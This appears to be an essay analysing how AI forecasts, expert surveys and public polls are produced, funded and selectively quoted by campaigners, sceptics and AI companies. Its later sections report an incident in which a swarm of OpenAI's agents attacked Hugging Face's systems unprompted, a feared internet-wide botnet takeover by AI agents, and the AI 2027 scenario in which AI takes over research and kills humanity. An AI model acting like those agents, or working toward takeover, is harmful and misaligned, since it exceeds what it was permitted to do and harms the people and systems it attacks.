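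The tournament's experts know more about AI than the superforecasters, but they weren't a random sample of the field. About 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. The superforecasters had proved themselves, but on other subjects and over shorter periods. Early results haven't settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between accuracy on the questions resolved so far and beliefs about long-term risk.

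A speaker who cites only one group is therefore also choosing the answer. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, a result that people rarely quote. A sceptic can fairly use the 0.38 percent estimate to argue that extinction is unlikely, but using it to argue that nobody should spend more on AI risk contradicts how the group that gave the estimate chose to divide the money.

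### Two experts, opposite beliefs, one answer

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years. Each month it surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Of the 76 industry panelists at the launch, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which makes them interested parties. Their presence doesn't seem to have tilted the early results. FRI compared the expert groups in pairs on each relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8 percent of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. With groups this small, a modest difference could go undetected.

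In the first round of its LEAP panel, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid versions of AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. FRI then asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23 percent. In its November 2025 report, FRI wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

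A share of a panel isn't a probability, and the two can be very far apart. According to titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who took the problem up with FRI, the institute scores these answers by squared error. The best answer is then an average of the possible shares, weighted by how likely each is. Let P be the expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who will say "rapid" if it happens, and b the share who will say it anyway if it doesn't:

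best answer = P × a + (1 − P) × b

An engineer might be 90 percent sure that progress will be rapid but think her fellow panelists are stubborn. She might expect 25 percent of them to admit it if it happens, and 5 percent to say "rapid" if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share who will say "rapid" would then be 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 5, or 23 percent.

An economist on the same panel gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance. He expects 80 percent of panelists to recognise it if it happens, and 20 percent to believe it happened because of hype if it doesn't. His best estimate of the share who will say it happened is therefore 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20, which is also 23 percent. A report that describes both answers as "a 23 percent chance of rapid progress" misstates the engineer's probability by 67 percentage points and the economist's by 18.

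These two are extreme, but a more ordinary expert also gives a distorted answer. If she expects one panelist in ten to choose wrongly whatever the outcome, an answer of 23 percent corresponds to a belief of about 16 percent, because mistaken votes add more to a small share than they remove from it. Her answer is certain to equal her belief only if she expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

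Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) raised the problem first, and compared it to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0 or 100 percent, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not might answer 100. The example is less damaging to FRI than Bouchard intended, because a forecaster who knows about squared-error scoring should answer 51 percent, which is also her probability of an eruption. But she has to know the scoring rule and work out its implications in the middle of a long survey.

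Many panelists probably didn't answer the question as it was worded. The description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. If most of the others also gave their own probability of rapid progress, then FRI's original sentence happened to be close to the truth, and its corrected sentence is less accurate. Rewording the report can't fix this, because nobody can tell from the answers how many panelists misread the question.

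FRI asked respondents to predict the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has come true. An organiser couldn't then score a direct question, but it could count the votes. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, also gave the example of Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say could still be informative, and FRI can reward him for getting it right. In reply, titotal accepted that FRI needs some questions it can score, but said that a single question can't separate what Bob thinks about AI from what he thinks about the panel. On this view, it would be better to ask for the probability directly and then add a question about the panel. That seems right, and it would take each respondent perhaps a minute.

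By early December 2025 FRI had changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to answer "rapid". Karger maintained that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that this was one question out of 18, but noted that only a handful of them dealt with AI progress in general and that FRI had cited this one twice in its announcement. It was also the figure most likely to be repeated, because policymakers want to know the chance of very rapid progress. For a few weeks they could quote 23 percent as that chance, although the panelists had not been asked to estimate it.

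Bouchard also made a complaint that the correction doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Panelists who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Bouchard put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Later evidence counts against the programming part of that estimate. By May 2026 METR had measured a time horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at an 80 percent success rate, and horizons are longer at the 50 percent rate that the scenario implies. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Still, when the slowest scenario includes considerable progress, people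 may treat that progress as the minimum, and FRI would have to test a different set of scenarios to find out.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed its approach somewhat for a later question about AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026 in which panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The answers are at least probabilities, but they still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. AGI here means a commercially available system that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

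The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that a majority verdict would be reached and, if it was, a median date of 2050. Readers can easily overlook that this date is conditional. Combining the 80 percent with the other dates FRI gives implies that the typical expert sees a 50 percent chance of a majority verdict by the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

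Metaculus' date that spring was about 2032. LEAP's much higher bar must explain some of the gap, and so must the wait for a majority of experts to agree that it has been met. But Metaculus is stricter in one respect, since it requires a robot while LEAP leaves out physical work, so the definitions can't easily account for the whole gap. Metaculus forecasters chose to take part, while FRI recruited its panel, and the two groups may expect different things.

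### Who pays, and who picks the questions

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported AI Impacts and has also paid for much of this work. It gave Metaculus $5.5 million and said that better forecasting tools would help with planning in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". It later added $3 million and, in April 2024, the $2.75 million recorded in its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024). Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists about $6.3 million for FRI over three years, partly to develop forecasting as a way to "reduce existential risk".

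There is little evidence that this money buys particular forecasts. The foundation can't tell 1,900 Metaculus users what to predict. FRI published the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk, which is unhelpful to anyone raising money on the basis of that risk. FRI also corrected the LEAP report after two people criticized it on an internet forum.

Funders have more influence over which questions forecasters answer than over the answers. The clearest example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute left a question about catastrophic pandemics out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked about pathogens in a separate survey afterwards. That was probably a sensible precaution, but it meant that participants did not spend four months debating pandemic risk as they did AI risk.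 The two sets of estimates therefore differ in quality for a reason unrelated to the risks.

Funders sometimes commission the questions directly. Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* describes a $121,124 contract under which Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI development. It covered hardware, benchmark performance, research trends, and economic and financial impact. Metaculus also offers clients their own tournaments, private versions of the platform, and the services of its best forecasters. Even if every forecast were honest, a company or campaign could presumably ask ten questions in private and publish only the two answers that helped it.

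The choice of questions affects public debate even when everyone sees all the answers. A minister's adviser can find several estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction, with medians and ranges. The adviser will find much less on the chance that AI will help a government stay in power permanently, or leave most people worse off without killing them, because the tournament measured deaths and left out such outcomes. The adviser may well conclude that extinction is the serious risk because it is the one with numbers. Gartner influenced the English council in a similar way, by deciding which suppliers counted as candidates.

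Shared funding also matters when someone cites several of these sources together. Sarma and colleagues say the move towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, which they treat as independent methods. They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Metaculus and FRI largely meet that standard, since neither is an AI company. But Open Philanthropy has supported the best-known survey, the best-known platform, the institute behind LEAP and the most influential of the computing models. The forecasters gave their own answers, so their agreement is still evidence, but it is weaker evidence that AGI was the right thing to ask about, because one foundation's priorities helped lead all of these sources to ask about it.

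## How do campaigners and sceptics use forecasts?

In the spring of 2023, people campaigning for slower AI development adopted the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. Two years later, people who doubt that AGI is near began repeating that 76 percent of AI researchers think today's methods won't produce it. Both slogans come from real surveys, but people left out important details as they repeated them.

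### "Half of AI researchers"

The first slogan comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the round before the one that gave the 2047 date. The team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 replied. On the question with five outcomes, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent, as in 2023. Grace (2022) explains that this category seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two direct questions and put each to a random subset of respondents.

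Both questions were about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent when the cause was future AI advances in general, and 10 percent when it was human inability to control advanced AI. Grace summarised the two medians as 5 to 10 percent.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, cited the higher figure in a widely watched presentation. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quotes Harris's version. In a later New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

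A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to an approaching asteroid in Time magazine's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He leads the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tegmark asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave the asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* later repeated the claim but misreported the survey as a set of conversations that Harris and Raskin had held themselves.

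| Version | Who answered | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question | 162 authors from two conferences | Human inability to control future advanced AI | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Harris, in BroBible | "AI researchers" | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |
| Harari and colleagues | "Over 700 top academics and researchers" | Future AI systems | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
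| Tegmark | "AI researchers" | AI | Extinction |
| Manila Bulletin | Researchers Harris and Raskin "spoke to" | Human inability to control AI | Extinction |

Every version in the table leaves out the 5 percent median from the broader question. Harari and colleagues kept the full outcome but attributed the answers of 162 people to more than 700. They also overstated the respondents' credentials, describing people who had published conference papers as "top academics" and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

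### Which objections hold up?

Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, made the most thorough attack on the slogan. He writes for Warp News and signs himself "The Angry Optimist", so he has a reputation at stake too. His main complaint is that only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted answered the question, which he calls a response rate of 4 percent. But the survey showed it only to a random subset, so the 162 are a fair sample of the people who took part. The usual margin of error for a share near one half is

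1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

or about 8 percentage points. If everyone who took the survey had answered this question, somewhere between 42 and 58 percent would probably have given a figure of at least 10 percent. "About half" is a reasonable description of that. The overall response rate of 17 percent is a bigger worry, for the same reasons as in 2023.

Sundin counts 81 of the 162 respondents as answering 10 percent or more, which is exactly half and doesn't fit the published median. If the other 81 had answered below 10 percent and even one person had answered exactly 10, the median would have been below 10. Since 10 is one of the most natural answers to give, the true share was probably somewhat more than half.

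His complaint about the choice of question is much stronger. Campaigners had two direct questions to choose from and quoted the one whose median answer was twice as high, even though it covers only part of the risk. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be noise or could come from the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to. The same gap appeared in 2023 with many more respondents, which makes noise a poor explanation. If the wording raises people's estimates, a speaker who quotes only that question is presenting the distortion as expert opinion.

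This objection weakens the 10 percent median more than the word "half". On the question with five outcomes, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. By Sundin's count, 559 people answered that question, so its margin of error is about 4 points. Harris could have defended the almost equally alarming claim that nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. For 2023, IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives the equivalent shares as 38 percent on the question with five outcomes and 41 to 51 percent on the direct ones. The same article calls the 5 percent medians "means", when the means were about three times as high, so careless retelling can also make researchers look less worried than they are.

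A sceptic could make equally selective slogans from the 2022 results. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. A 2019 survey by another team, which worded a similar question differently, found a median of 2 percent. Sundin points out that 110 people gave at least even odds to an "extremely good" outcome, while only 50 gave them to an extremely bad one. He offers the mock headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" to show how easy it is to make such a slogan.

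A lower number would hardly have weakened the campaigners' case, since few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing or ignore an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The campaigners therefore had little to gain by picking the question that produced the higher figure. This was a legitimating use by the test of doubling or halving the figure.

The comparisons with engineers and astronomers matter more than the exact figure, because they suggest that AI researchers have knowledge that they don't have. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and check it the next night. Engineers who doubt their own plane presumably know which part might fail. Sundin objects that with AGI there is no plane yet, or even a blueprint, and that asking researchers about it is like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. He is right that researchers lack this expertise,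 and the inconsistent answers to the two direct questions support him. But the same lack of expertise means that researchers can't promise AGI will be safe.

Campaigners also quote individuals, which gives them more freedom in which estimate to cite. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, has given different estimates of the risk from AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports his estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him in 2024 putting it at more than 50 percent. The same page reports survey results more carefully than Tegmark did, since it keeps the original phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

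### The sceptics' 76 percent

The second slogan comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) recruited 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics and surveyed its wider community. The survey had 475 respondents, about 20 percent of them students. Two-thirds of respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19 percent gave a company.

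On one survey question, 76 percent of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. In *Tip the Scales*, Landymore called the result a "resounding rebuff" to the technology industry. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* did the same in its headline. This wording is narrower than the original question, which covered every current method, including ones that have little to do with language.

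Live Science also described the respondents as "industry experts", though fewer than one in five worked mainly in corporate research. It treated the absence of OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 as a sign that progress had stalled, but OpenAI released the model that August.

The sampling problem is worse here than in the campaigners' case, because AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions about, while a computer picked the 162 people in AI Impacts' small group. Just over 55 percent of AAAI's respondents chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. The chapter on embodied AI warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. If the AGI questions drew a share in the same range, the 76 percent describes the opinions of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose to answer them.

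Live Science reported that 79 percent of respondents to the same survey thought perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality, without mentioning how few had answered. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* records that only 36 percent of respondents chose to answer on the topic. The 79 percent is therefore about 135 of roughly 170 people, out of 475 surveyed. A critic who dismisses "half of AI researchers" because of the 162 can't consistently quote the 79 percent.

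Even with a perfect sample, the 76 percent wouldn't give a date for AGI. It concerns one route, and researchers may find another. Suppose two people both think scaling has a 20 percent chance of producing AGI by 2035, so both tick "unlikely". One thinks that if scaling fails, there is a 50 percent chance that a new method will succeed by then. Her total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

or 60 percent. The other gives new methods only a 10 percent chance, and his total is 28 percent. They gave AAAI the same answer, but one expects AGI by 2035 and the other doesn't. The result is also compatible with AI Impacts' date of 2047, which leaves more than two decades for new ideas.

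The AAAI result is still useful against forecasts that predict AGI by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Forecasters who do this assume that scaling works, which a group of people who know the field doubted in 2024 or 2025. The group may have been wrong, and it's unclear which later techniques they would have counted as "current approaches", but forecasters who rely on that assumption should respond to their doubts.

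The figure also does not measure risk, because a person can doubt that today's methods will produce AGI and still fear what happens when another method does. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the report, told Live Science that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". But he also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which repeats Alan Turing's 1951 warning that we should expect machines to take control.

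Other writers described the survey differently. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 percent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. The headline of RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same survey, is hard to reconcile with a "dead end".

### AI 2027: a forecast in the form of a story

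Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published AI 2027 with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over AI research, and it has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing a Chinese rival and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

The authors meant the scenario as a serious forecast, but its two endings also serve as an argument for slowing down, which saves everyone in the story. That argument would be the same if every date were ten years later. This helps explain why Elmore could recommend the scenario for outreach while caring little about timelines.

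The dates came partly from a statistical model. It started from METR's time horizons, projected how fast they would grow, and estimated when AI would handle tasks long enough to replace human programmers. In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later took up the error in FRI's expert panel, published a long critique of the model. One target was its assumption, in many of its simulated futures, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for all the doublings that could ever follow is

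5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in a little over four years, however long a task the authors require. With this curve, the required length makes little difference, though a reader would expect it to be one of the most important choices in the model. The authors defended the curve by arguing that each doubling of task length may need fewer new skills, so that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks is easier than going from one hour to two. This is a good reason to consider accelerating growth, but it doesn't establish how fast the acceleration should be.

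In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. He may not have drawn the intended lesson, since a story about a close race with China can also persuade readers to speed up AI development. In September 2026 the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown, and Trump gave the US lead over China as a reason.

The title also led many people to take 2027 as the authors' median forecast for AGI. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. A forecaster's most likely year and median can differ a good deal. Suppose she gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 16 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative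 probability doesn't pass 50 percent until 2030. When Kokotajlo's median moved to around 2030 in late 2025, it looked to people who had made this mistake like a three-year shift, although his median had moved by about two years.

His forecast was also much more uncertain than a headline could show. In January 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 10 percent by 2027 and at 90 percent only by 2195.

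The dates then moved earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier.

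Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had released a new version of its time horizon measurements and recent models had kept up the fast trend. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose an AI can manage one-hour tasks and needs to reach tasks that take one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That requires eleven doublings, which take about five years at 5.5 months each and less than four years at 4 months each. Lowering the requirement from three working years to one saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The actual forecast uses a more complicated model, but in this version roughly a quarter of the total change comes from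 lowering the requirement, which was based on one man's impression of one product.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to company researchers who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate AI research. Those researchers are interested parties, but the authors argue that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some expecting it must count slightly in its favour. This reasoning is sound as long as the weight stays small.

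The authors deserve credit for revising their numbers publicly, in both directions, and giving their reasons. People who cite AI 2027 often don't keep up with the changes. A campaigner can still hand out a scenario with 2027 in the title when its authors expect a later date, and a sceptic can cite the 2025 delay without mentioning that the authors reversed much of it within months.

### Five polls and a choice of headlines

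Campaigners can also cite public opinion, which is easier to measure than the arrival of AGI, though poll results are just as sensitive to wording as AGI forecasts. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Whether "the use" of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
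| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | What companies should do about powerful AI, with stopping or slowing lasting "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
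| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac finished polling nine days apart, but CBS found 55 percent in favor of stopping or slowing and Quinnipiac found 77 percent. Sampling error can't explain the 22-point gap, since the margin of error on the difference is only about 4 points. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of it. Only its "stop" and "slow down" options mention safety, so someone who mainly wants safety checks before companies go further has to choose one of them. CBS's options gave no safety reason and no end date, so stopping sounded permanent.

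YouGov worked on two of the polls and got 55 percent in one and 71 percent in the other, a little over two weeks later. One sampled adults and the other registered voters, but they also asked different kinds of questions, and it is easier to say that something is moving too quickly than to say that companies should slow it down.

A group that wants a pause could say that 77 percent of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, and that almost a third want them to stop. An industry lobbyist could reply, citing other polling, that only 12 percent want them to stop and 44 percent want them to keep the current pace or speed up. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", which supports part of the lobbyist's case. Both the group and the lobbyist would be quoting reputable pollsters accurately.

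A strategist could also use polls to argue either that Republican voters want a slowdown or that they don't. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54 percent of Republicans hold that view. Fox also found 54 percent, and the Economist poll found 59 percent, but only 41 percent of Republicans told CBS that companies should stop or slow down.

Someone could also present answers to two different questions as a trend. Fox found 59 percent in January and the Economist poll found 71 percent in October, both among registered voters, but Fox asked about the *use* of AI and the Economist poll asked about its *advance*. A person may be happy with how quickly offices are adopting chatbots and still be alarmed by what the laboratories are building, so the 12-point difference does not establish a change in opinion. Opinion may well have shifted over a year of security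 incidents involving AI agents, but measuring the shift would require asking the same question more than once.

However the question was worded, a majority in all five polls thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. A campaigner could therefore defend the claim "more than half" more easily than "77 percent". In a democracy, politicians have reason to pay attention to a stable majority, even though most of the people in it have no special knowledge of how dangerous AI is.

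None of the five questions mentioned the possible downsides of a slowdown. Trump argues that a slowdown would make the US lose its lead over China. Support would probably be lower if pollsters added "even if China gets ahead", and higher if they added "to reduce the risk of losing control of AI".

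## What do AI companies gain from their own forecasts?

Campaigners and sceptics mostly take their numbers from surveys and polls, while AI companies make their own forecasts about products they intend to sell, and often attach a request. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to a White House call for ideas on AI policy by writing that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, reason through a task for days or weeks, and operate laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections.

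### Chips, electricity and government customers

Anthropic asked the government to control exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China and that existing rules didn't cover. It wanted a lower limit on the number of advanced chips that buyers in many other countries could order without a review. It also proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, because it projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It suggested that the administration find "every instance" in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to the work. US government agencies were already among Anthropic's customers.

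Only the request for electricity clearly depends on the date. If five-gigawatt training runs were ten years away, nobody would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. For export controls and federal use of AI, the forecast mostly adds urgency. A government that wants to stay ahead of China would probably want the controls even if powerful AI were due in 2035, and federal offices could use existing models to process text whatever happens in 2027.

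Anthropic's list wasn't purely self-serving. The company also asked the government to build its own ability to test AI models, and said that developers like itself should have to run such tests if evidence of critical risks emerged. It volunteered that its newest model was getting better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development.

Anthropic stated its forecast with more certainty in some places than in others. Its submission opens by saying that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and a page later uses the more careful "could emerge as soon as". In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In that essay, Amodei had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Someone who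 gives an event a 15 percent chance by early 2027 can honestly say that it "could" happen by then, but not that they expect it. The difference matters because officials rely on such statements. The European Commission, for example, has cited chief executives' predictions.

### Investors, recruits and lawmakers

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, which says "To build AI is to harness cognition itself" and adds that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good. The letter says the company was founded in large part to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. A forecast that AI will be enormously powerful gives investors a reason to buy into it, and if the forecast also includes danger, they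 have a reason to prefer the company that says it is careful.

Warnings also help with hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of its reputation for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but cautions that candidates may name a safety practice to seem like a good fit at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. Even so, Amodei's account suggests that a reputation for worrying about AI helps a company compete for researchers.

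Amodei also uses the speed of progress to argue for early regulation. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code. If that pace continues, he argues, lawmakers who wait for clear evidence of harm will act too late.

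In November, Amodei proposed a five-part law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the government could block dangerous models. People often suspect large companies of wanting such rules because they can afford to comply more easily than small companies can. An established company trying to reduce its own legal burdens would also ask Congress to override stricter state laws and limit lawsuits, but Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposes weakening liability and wants to leave the states free to go further in most areas.

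### The companies ask to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon become automated and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing committed no company to anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI said in a personal comment that going slower would help, but that nobody is willing to stop alone.

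In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued first that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

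His position depends on timing much more than Elmore's. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By this reasoning, someone who believed that dangerous swarms were ten years away should still be waiting to call for a pause.

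The timing also suits Anthropic. In 2023 it was a smaller company chasing OpenAI, but in November 2026 Amodei wrote that it had given up parts of its "commercial lead". A slowdown that binds everyone tends to keep companies in their current positions. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can take this as an admission that the proposal requires little sacrifice, although no company would join a slowdown that ruined it.

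### The case that it is all promotion

The AI Now Institute argues that repeated claims that AGI is near sustain investment in chips and data centres, which favours the few companies that already control them. It cites a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI in their contract as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute also argues that talk of extinction serves these companies by making flawed systems look all-powerful and by promoting the idea of an arms race in which the US must keep dangerous tools away from China. Anthropic's 2025 submission fits this description well, since it moves from powerful AI to Chinese competition to export controls.

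The institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Its backers promised broad advances in AI and warned that Japan would otherwise dominate the field, but the programme failed by its own standards. The precedent is good evidence that governments will pay for such promises. We can't infer much from it about whether today's promises will fail, because current systems already do a great deal that the earlier ones couldn't.

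*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that warnings of existential risk affect regulation by making discrimination and deepfakes look minor and by letting the makers of AI systems present themselves as the only people able to control them. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making in Europe, contrasts AI executives, who talk about a much larger harm that hasn't happened, with tobacco executives, who met in New York in 1953 and decided to ask for more research into the harm their products did. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives kept to it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated an extinction warning that AI executives had signed, and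 seconds later praised the industry's voluntary rules.

These events fit a strategy of distraction, but the worry predates the law it was supposedly used to weaken. AI Impacts asked researchers about catastrophic outcomes in 2016, and Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI safety that year. The March 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which doesn't sell AI. Executives could still have amplified an existing fear because it was useful, which is roughly what Kayser-Bril thinks happened. He doubts that they agreed on it at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed the message worked.

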